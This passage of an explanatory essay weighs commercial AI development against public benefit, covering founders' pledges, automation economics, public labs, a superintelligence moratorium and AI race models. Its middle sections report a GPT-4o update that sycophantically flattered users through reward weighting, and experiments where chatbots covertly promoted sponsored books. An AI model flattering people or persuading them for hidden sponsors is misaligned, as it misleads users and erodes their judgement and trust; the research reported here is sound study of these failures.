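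Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and $112 billion at the stock market listing price. However, Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have not decided when to give the money or to whom. The company also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, giving up to three for each one.

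| Arrangement | What determines when money is paid | Who could enforce payment |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposed) | A schedule based on profits | The distributor, under its contract |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board | State attorneys general can police its charitable purpose, but no schedule of payments exists |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No timetable announced | No outside body named so far |
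| Anthropic founders' pledge | Each founder | Nobody |

Anthropic owns its fund outright, so outsiders' rights will depend on rules that the company has promised to publish. A distributor under a Windfall Clause would be a separate organisation with a contract it could ask a court to enforce.

The existing arrangements nevertheless cover a larger share of profits than the clause would at most levels of profit. A 5 per cent stake is a claim on 5 per cent of all profits, and the illustrative schedule would require less than that until the company earned about 1.3 per cent of world output. The OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the restructuring, a share the clause would not require until profits reached nearly 13 per cent of world output.

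## The case for public direction, public laboratories or a halt

Some critics think private companies should not decide what to build, or at least not alone. A developer that promised to give away half its profits would still make that decision. Several economists want governments to change the taxes, grants and purchases that steer research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants publicly funded laboratories with no products to sell. The Future of Life Institute wants nobody, public or private, to build superintelligence for at least 15 years.

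### Why firms may replace too many workers

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that firms sometimes replace workers with machines even when society loses by it. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the whole wage it would save, but the wage usually overstates what the worker's time costs society. Part of the firm's saving is a loss to the worker, because people who lose a job tend to earn less afterwards. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) uses an average loss of about 15 per cent.

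Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and could earn $85 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same job for $90. If the firm buys the machine, it saves $10 and the worker loses $15, so society is $5 worse off. More generally, a firm automates when the machine's cost, m, is less than the wage, w. Society gains only when m < (1 − q) × w, where q is the share of the wage that the worker would lose. In this example q is 0.15, so any machine that costs between $85 and $100 is profitable for the firm but wasteful for society.

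Inventors develop what firms will buy, so the same gap draws research towards automation. Acemoglu estimated the effect from patents in 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, relying on the fact that countries with ageing workforces put more research into automation. He found that the best ratio of automation technology to other production technology would be at least 18 per cent below the ratio the market produces. The distortion costs about 1 per cent of consumption, or 0.2 per cent if only half of workers would lose pay. These figures describe industrial machinery, not modern AI, and even a 1 per cent loss is too small to justify a very large intervention by itself.

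In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) suspect that managers sometimes automate to weaken a union or to cut the pay of workers whose special skills give them bargaining power. They also think AI researchers see building machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal, which leaves less effort for tools that help people do their jobs. They admit that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes to replacing workers.

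### Why an efficient market may still fail workers

Acemoglu's argument depends on the market wasting resources. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any waste. In their basic model, firms choose whichever technology produces the most. If F is total output and A is the share of tasks that machines do, firms adjust A until a further change adds nothing:

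dF/dA = 0

A government that could move money freely between people would choose the same technology and then share out the income. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that voters would support such large transfers for long, and they point out that jobs also give people identity and meaning. So they consider a government that can affect incomes only through its choice of technology. With two groups, workers (L) and owners of capital (K), it would follow a different rule:

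θL × u′(cL) × dcL/dA + θK × u′(cK) × dcK/dA = 0

Here c is a group's income, dc/dA is how that income changes with more automation, u′(c) is how much an extra dollar is worth to the group, and θ is the weight the government gives the group. An extra dollar usually matters more to poorer people, so a government that cares about workers stops automation sooner than firms would.

The trade-off is easy to calculate in one of their models, where output is F = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A) and workers receive a share 1 − A of it. The table uses invented amounts of capital (K = 0.4) and labour (L = 0.6).

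| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the firms' choice) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Cutting automation from 40 to 30 per cent of tasks lowers output by 2 per cent and raises workers' income by 14 per cent. A government would choose about 30 per cent if capital owners were a fifth of the population, it counted everyone equally, and a 1 per cent rise in income were worth the same to rich and poor. Cuts below about 17 per cent reduce even workers' income, because their larger share no longer makes up for the smaller output.

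Firms would not stay at 30 per cent by themselves, because at that point a machine does a task for 36 per cent less than a worker. To keep them there, the government would have to tax machines that do the extra tasks at about 56 per cent.

In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering technology helps more when social safety nets are inefficient. Steering also becomes more useful as AI starts to reduce the value of labour, but only up to a threshold, after which redistribution works better. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek describes steering as a way to give governments time to set up a basic income that grows with the economy's income from machines, or to take public stakes in AI companies.

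### Taxes, subsidies and public purchasing

Tax is the most direct tool. American employers pay more tax when they hire people than when they buy software or equipment to do the same work. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the best combination of taxes on capital and labour would have raised employment by about 4 per cent in the 2010s. If Congress would accept only smaller changes, an additional tax on automation would help.

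*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason for such a tax. Workers who lose their jobs spend less at many businesses, so a firm keeps all the savings from its layoffs but bears only a small share of the lost demand. The paper proposes taxing firms for each task they automate and suggests giving the revenue to displaced workers. The tax office would have to know how many tasks each firm had automated, although records of AI purchases may make this easier. Faivre and Cen report that research on South Korea's so-called robot tax, which changed a tax credit for investment in automation, found it a potentially cost-effective way to create jobs. They also cite sceptics who think such taxes are hard to define and administer.

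Governments can also pay for the research they want. The American government spent almost $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, and Acemoglu and colleagues would direct some of this money to AI that works well alongside people. They would also offer prizes, so that officials can reward results instead of choosing a supplier at the start.

Governments could influence AI much more through their purchasing than through grants. American government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and governments fund 92 per cent of school spending. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, could pay nurses to do more of what doctors now do if AI helped them do it well. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to make hospitals adopt electronic records. About 10 per cent of hospitals had them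 at the time, and within a decade nearly all did.

### Whether planners can recognise a helpful invention

Steering works only if someone can tell which inventions help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In a reply titled *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans argues that the two halves of this definition conflict, because expertise earns money partly by being scarce. For example, a tool that lets nurses diagnose patients helps nurses but may reduce doctors' pay. Gans adds that schools also make skills less scarce, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

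Taxi driving illustrates the difficulty. Navigation and ride-hailing apps let people drive for a living without knowing the city. By Acemoglu and colleagues' count, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. Their earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average. An official in 2000 could hardly have predicted this, and people can still reasonably disagree about whether it was good for workers.

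Korinek and Stiglitz reach the similarly surprising result that, if machines and workers depend on each other, better machines can raise wages more than tools that make the workers themselves more productive, because such tools act like an increase in the supply of labour. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from a free-market think tank, concludes that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that Washington cannot plan.

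Acemoglu had partly answered this in 2023. He accepts that governments have often failed to pick winning technologies, so he concentrates on distortions that economists can measure. Equalising taxes on labour and software, for example, removes a bias without requiring anyone to judge a particular invention. This is a good defence of tax reform, but it works less well for grants and public purchasing, where an official has to choose between products.

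The usefulness of the economists' proposals also depends on how soon AGI arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues believe it is distant and call it "foolish" to plan as if it were certain. But if AI could soon do most intellectual work better than people, tools that help human experts would not stay useful for long. The proposals, such as a tax on automation or better tools for nurses, also would not prevent an accident with a dangerous model.

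### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is mainly concerned with such accidents. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he considers what people could do about a "rogue AI", a system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not people gave it those goals. Regulation would reduce the danger, but some countries would have weak rules, and criminals would ignore the rules altogether. He therefore wants defensive AI that is more intelligent than any rogue system, and asks who could safely build it.

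He thinks a company would have the wrong incentives. An AI that cannot act on its own is safer, but has fewer commercial uses. Investors would want the company to sell more autonomous AI and to keep its discoveries from competitors. A government might be no better, since it could use the same AI against other countries or its domestic opponents.

Bengio proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, independent of governments but mostly funded by them. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computers. It would have links to the United Nations so that poorer countries are not left out. The laboratories would share discoveries with each other but keep many of them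 from the public, because an attacker could learn from them how to get round the defences. They would pass on safe by-products, such as advances in medicine, to universities and companies.

Bostrom's "CERN for AGI" model has a single joint laboratory, which would be cheaper than a network because its members would not have to buy several sets of computers or hire several teams. Bengio prefers a network so that if one member country became a dictatorship, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of similar strength.

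### Cost, delay and state power

Bengio does not give a budget, but his plan would be expensive, because laboratories cannot defend against the most capable AI without computers on the same scale. Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, about 27 times what the American government was spending on AI research each year. CERN itself costs its members less than $2 billion a year. Twenty democracies contributing $4 billion each would raise $80 billion a year. Rich countries could afford this, since it is less than 2 per cent of what Americans spend on health care, but their legislatures would have to approve the money every year with no revenue in return.

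A public programme costs less if it doesn't try to build the most powerful model. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, proposes an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. The American government would pay for provably secure software, security controls built into computer chips, and methods of proving mathematically that an AI system has a particular feature, such as an off-switch. These are largely public goods, so the programme would be useful even if private developers spent far more.

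Delay is harder to avoid. Bengio concedes that a company could probably raise money faster, and in 2023 he already thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away. Governments would have to agree on membership, funding, secrecy and control before the laboratories opened. A few countries could start sooner under temporary terms, as the founders of Intelsat did, but they would still have to recruit researchers whom companies pay extremely well.

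Bengio takes seriously the objection that public laboratories would give states too much power. He warns that if the law let only a few laboratories work on the most dangerous systems, the people running them could threaten democracy. His proposal to divide the work between countries is a sensible precaution, but two of his other proposals make abuse more likely. Secrecy would prevent voters from checking what the laboratories were doing, and close cooperation with national security agencies would give those agencies an early view of very powerful technology. A laboratory funded mostly by governments may also find it hard to refuse them, much as a company finds it hard to refuse its investors.

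### Tool AI

Aguirre would rather not build such powerful systems, at least for now. He would forbid systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent to a high degree, and allow the rest, which he calls "Tool AI". For example, an auction bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable at one task. A system that combines two of the three properties would be more useful and more dangerous, so its developers would have to take more care.

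People must also be able to control the tool. They should make the important decisions themselves, and where a system acts alone, its developer should state and justify the probability that it will do something it shouldn't. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already publish such figures. Nobody can yet calculate them for a large neural network, so this standard would be hard to meet even for systems that Aguirre wants to allow.

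Aguirre thinks that, if we gave up AGI, "we may lose surprisingly little". People have barely begun to use the AI that exists, and many of the best systems for science are narrow. Biologists who want to cure a disease could use powerful tools without a data centre full of artificial biologists. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can always build AGI later, whereas they may be unable to undo a disaster.

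Tool AI would still cause some of the harms that worry the economists. Aguirre expects it to displace a huge number of workers over several years and thinks governments will probably have to provide some form of basic income or assets. He also expects companies to use it to manipulate people and capture their attention. He favours public or nonprofit AI development and assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

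The boundary between a tool and AGI would be hard to police. OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher would count as AGI, since it would be capable, fairly general and able to work alone. But Aguirre would allow developers to combine several limited systems into one that is both highly general and highly capable, if people strictly control the whole. A company could build such a system and then gradually reduce the human role to approving whatever it suggests. Regulators would have to decide when control had become a formality, and the company would earn more if they decided late.

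### The 15-year moratorium

The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) calls for a pause on training new frontier models until governments have adequate oversight and safety rules, and for a moratorium on superintelligence lasting at least 15 years. The institute first asked for a training pause in March 2023, in an open letter that proposed six months and attracted more than 30,000 signatures, including Bengio's.

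The moratorium would not end automatically after 15 years. Developers would first have to offer provable safety guarantees in proportion to the risks, and build superintelligence "in pursuit of widespread benefit". People all over the world would also have to take part in deciding whether to go ahead, and consent to it.

The institute does not say who would judge whether developers had met the conditions, or how eight billion people could consent. Without a procedure, the moratorium could easily become permanent. Some supporters would accept that, since they think anyone who wants to put everyone at risk should need permission first. The conditions would also rule out part of Bengio's plan, because defensive AI that is smarter than people would be superintelligence.

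#### What people would lose by waiting

Many people would die while waiting for AGI, so Aguirre is not quite right that almost everyone would still receive its benefits. About 62 million people die each year, or 930 million over 15 years. Purely as an illustration, if superintelligence would otherwise arrive immediately and prevent a tenth of those deaths, waiting 15 years would lead to 93 million more deaths.

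An accident that wiped out humanity would kill about 8.3 billion people. On these numbers, the moratorium would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than 1.1 percentage points, or by more than 5.6 points if superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths. The case for waiting is therefore strong for anyone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent and that 15 years of research would remove most of it, but weak for anyone who thinks the risk is below 1 per cent or that researchers cannot learn to make superintelligence safe without building it. Tool AI would also prevent some of the deaths, so waiting would lose fewer lives.

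#### Whether anyone could enforce it

The institute wants binding rules because it does not trust companies to pause voluntarily under intense pressure from rivals. Some AI companies have also proposed slowing down together. Aguirre's main method is a cap on the computing power developers can use, with security features in the chips to help enforce it. Large data centres are expensive and hard to hide, so a cap is easier to check than a ban on an idea.

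A cap on computing power would become less effective as software improved. Suppose that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. After 15 years, work that had required a $10 billion data centre would take about $300,000 worth of computers, and inspectors could not watch everyone who bought that many. Governments would have to either keep lowering the cap, which would gradually restrict ordinary uses, or limit research into making AI more efficient. The pause on frontier training would slow that research somewhat.

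Countries would also have to want to comply. Aguirre argues that a race between the United States and China would only determine "which nation superintelligence gets first", so neither would win. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* similarly says that runaway AI is in no country's interest. Leaders who believe this have good reason to keep an agreement, but a government that thought it could control superintelligence would have a strong incentive to cheat, particularly if it expected others to comply.

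Reliable enforcement would need inspectors with access to data centres, including military ones, in every major country, and a way to stop any government that refused them. The Future of Life Institute opposes extreme concentrations of power in governments as well as companies, so it would also have to find a way to limit the inspectors' power.

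## How far do profit and public benefit diverge in practice?

The case for public direction over commercial development gets stronger the more often profit leads AI developers away from what is good for people. The best-documented example is from April 2025, when a version of ChatGPT flattered its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The flattering model of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

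The cause was partly how OpenAI scores answers during training. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

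Some invented scores show how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 30 per cent it wins by 7.1 to 6.9, but at 40 per cent the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Starting from 20 per cent, two changes that each add 10 percentage points to the weight of approval would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

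Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings look good.

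A company that needs people to come back has a reason to train on what they like, and here OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts. It did not knowingly choose profit over its users, since a thumbs-up is not revenue and it gave up the flattering model quickly. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all.

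Some customers were also attached to GPT-4o even without the April update. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### What flattery does to users

Flattery can harm people's judgement while making them like the product more. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to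 the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

The effects of longer use seem to be small. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), those who talked to a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral one. The first group spent no less time with other people. When another 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*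 (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that people kept wanting AI that sought a relationship with them, although four weeks of use brought no detectable psychological or social benefit.

The main evidence against these worries comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate.

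Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that the market demands ever more flattery. People enjoyed an extra-flattering version of a model less and found it less useful, and a comparison of 102 other models showed no increase in flattery over time. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that moderately relationship-seeking AI was the most appealing. Commercial pressure therefore seems to favour flattery only up to a point.

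The studies also make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with a more honest one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison was with no AI. Both results can be true if companies sell advice that is better than none but worse than they could provide. This shortfall may matter most in personal quarrels, where a flattering chatbot is given only one side of the story.

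### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a company a second customer, whose interests can conflict with the user's. In 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). But in January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would introduce advertising. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers or design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend in it.

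The first ads in ChatGPT appeared in the United States on February 9. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that only adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see them, in labelled boxes separate from the answer. OpenAI chooses ads based on the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. People can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer free messages. At first, OpenAI kept ads away from topics such as health and politics.

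OpenAI soon relaxed some of these limits. In April it stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the change log in its *Ad policies* (2026). The rules still bar ads from conversations that reveal, for example, a serious illness, grief, severe money trouble or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. In August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the launch announcement still gave the original limits. It also reported that a company selling ad-tracking software had found ads on 29 per cent of the healthcare prompts it tested. Those prompts were commercial queries, so the figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rules.

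OpenAI has a strong incentive to show more ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion and weekly users at more than 1 billion by the end of August, or less than $1 per user per year. Many of those users do not see ads, but the gap with established advertising businesses is still very large. Meta, for instance, took in about $50 in 2024 for each daily user of its apps.

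The promise to keep ads out of answers could also become expensive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. They measured detection as the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero.

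| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

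OpenAI's current ads resemble simple placement, which had little effect on what people chose. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, more than twice as many chose a sponsored book, and labels did not significantly reduce this effect. A developer that earned a commission on each sale could therefore gain a lot by breaking the promise, and few users would notice.

The harm in this experiment was modest. When Salvi and colleagues offered readers $1 in exchange for their book, those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep it. Only about 5 percentage points fewer kept it after learning which books were sponsored. Persuading someone to take out a bad loan would do much more damage.

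### Free access, free science and products held back

The estimates of consumer surplus suggest, however, that people get a great deal from AI companies that they do not pay for. Prices have also fallen steeply. In March 2023, OpenAI charged other firms $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. In July 2024, it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini to read the same amount, and people preferred GPT-4o mini to GPT-4 in blind comparisons. Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others give away models that anyone can download and run.

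Some of the free work is scientific. In 2022, Google DeepMind and a European research institute published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins. Biologists use the free database to study diseases and design drugs.

DeepMind shared less of the next version, which had more obvious commercial value. In May 2024 it released AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins bind to possible drugs, without the code, and scientists could use it only through a website with restrictions. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. After researchers protested, DeepMind released the code that November, but only for non-commercial use.

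Companies have also held products back. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which let OpenAI define the market. In March 2024, OpenAI announced a tool that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but withheld it from general release because of the risk of fraud. These decisions probably cost money, though caution can also protect a company's reputation, and neither company has published what it gave up.

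### Diseases of people who cannot pay

Profit and public benefit diverge most predictably where people have great need and little money. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year, mostly in poor countries. Governments, charities and companies together spend about $4 billion a year on research into tuberculosis, malaria, HIV and other diseases that mainly affect poor countries, while the drug industry spends more than $200 billion a year on all its research.

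Profit and public benefit can diverge when a company chooses between two drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one would cure 10 million people who can pay $40 each, and the other would relieve a milder condition in 1 million people who can pay $10,000 each. The first drug would bring in $400 million and the second $10 billion. If each cost $1 billion to develop, only the second would be profitable, although the first might save far more lives.

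AI companies' spending follows a similar pattern. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs agreed to look for drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis for $82.5 million upfront and up to almost $3 billion later. Two years later, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 clinics in African countries by 2028. That is about 0.25 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion, partly for health, which could change the comparison depending on how much goes to the diseases of poor countries.

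AI might also make drugs for neglected diseases profitable. If it cut the cost of developing the tuberculosis drug in the example from $1 billion to $200 million, a company could make a $200 million profit. However, much of the cost of a new drug comes from clinical trials, which AI predictions cannot simply replace. Free tools such as AlphaFold also help. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a nonprofit, has used it in its search for treatments for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. Developers therefore contribute to neglected uses, but they have little commercial reason to devote their best researchers and most of their computers to those uses.

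### Who measures a company's benefit

Public benefit corporations are supposed to track such things in the reports they owe shareholders at least every two years. Each report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress and facts based on those standards, but the board chooses the standards. According to *AI Governance*, an article from the investment firm Variant, the report can also stay private and needs no outside review. A company's charter or bylaws can require more, such as public reports or outside certification.

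Vague missions are harder to enforce. Variant cites the egg company Vital Farms, whose listed benefits include "bringing joy to our customers", and argues that no fact could prove that a company had failed at most such missions. It suggests that an AI company add to its mission a condition that a court could check, such as releasing frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. That would help with safety, but a company could pass every evaluation and still release models that flatter users, or neglect diseases such as tuberculosis.

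It would also be very hard to measure whether Anthropic had failed in its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Associated Press article that ABC News carried in November 2026 reports experts' view that the company's filing gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The political scientist Sarah Kreps described "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. Their sincerity does little to prevent error when the same people choose the measure, collect the data and write the report. As a listed company, Anthropic needs an outside auditor to check its accounts, but not its claims about benefiting humanity.

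### Asking the public

If developers should not define benefit alone, they could ask the people AI is supposed to benefit. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, what rules an AI should follow. Participants voted online on each other's proposals and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model.

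About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained one model on each version. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's actual constitution. Anthropic's staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

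In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to run experiments, after nearly 1,000 had applied. One team, which included Ryan Lowe, asked 500 Americans which values should guide ChatGPT's answers to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. It then asked them which of those values were wiser than others. About 89 per cent thought the result was fair, even if their own values were not judged the wisest.

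OpenAI then set up a small team to continue this work. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people around the world, who mostly agreed with its rules for how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules where respondents disagreed, and rejected or postponed other changes.

These experiments show that ordinary people can help write sensible rules at modest cost. The participants' emphasis on impartiality, compared with the flattery episode, suggests that people who click thumbs-up on a flattering answer may ask for an objective one when they have time to think. A company that wants to know what benefits its users therefore needs to ask for their considered judgement as well as track their clicks.

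However, the companies kept the final say and asked participants only how models should behave. They did not ask whether ChatGPT should carry advertising, how much of its income OpenAI should spend on poor countries, or when to release a dangerous model. A thousand Americans also cannot represent the rest of the world, and no survey can reach the future generations whom longtermists want to include.

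### What data would settle the question

Most of the missing evidence is in the companies' own records. Before OpenAI changes ChatGPT, it often gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. It could also ask both groups a month later whether ChatGPT's advice had helped them. Independent researchers could then be allowed to compare the answers with the effect on revenue. Changes that raised revenue but left people worse off would be direct evidence that profit and public benefit diverge.

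Counting those changes would not be enough, because a few could do most of the harm. Suppose 100 changes all raise revenue, but 90 of them each benefit users by $1 million and the other 10 each harm users by $20 million. Then 90 per cent of the changes would be good for both the company and its users, but users would still lose $110 million overall.

Outside auditors could also test whether ChatGPT recommends a company's products more often after that company buys ads. Developers could publish how much of their computing power goes to paying customers, safety research, free science and poor countries, and estimate the revenue they lost whenever they delayed or withheld a product. Even complete records of this kind would be little help in judging the risk of rare catastrophes, because a company that took a one-in-a-thousand risk would usually profit without the catastrophe happening.

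## Do competition and the need for capital leave room for restraint?

A developer that knew exactly which of its decisions harmed people might still not change them if its rivals carried on as before. The standard theory of this problem is a race model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced it to study when competing teams would take dangerous risks to build advanced AI first. Bova and colleagues later combined this model with the Windfall Clause.

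### A race in which caution costs speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, as in Bova and colleagues' version, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and its safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster. If it avoids one, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If a disaster happens, every team gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.

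Suppose two teams have μ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose a safety of 0.8, either could gain by cutting its safety by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

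In general, n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability will choose a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The two teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 each. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that chose full safety alone, against a rival with a safety level of 0.5, would win only one race in eight.

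Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because each team thinks it is less likely to win. It therefore cares less about flaws in its own AI but is just as eager to get ahead. Hostility between teams adds to the danger because it makes losing worse.

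Knowledge also adds to the danger, which is more surprising. When two very hostile teams each know only their own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The most capable team possible therefore chooses 0.5, the same level it would choose without knowing its capability, and any weaker team takes more risk. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it has almost no room for caution when a rival is close behind.

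More teams can occasionally help. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Skill matters much more than risk-taking in that race, and five teams are more likely than two to include one skilled enough to win safely.

### The assumptions behind the danger

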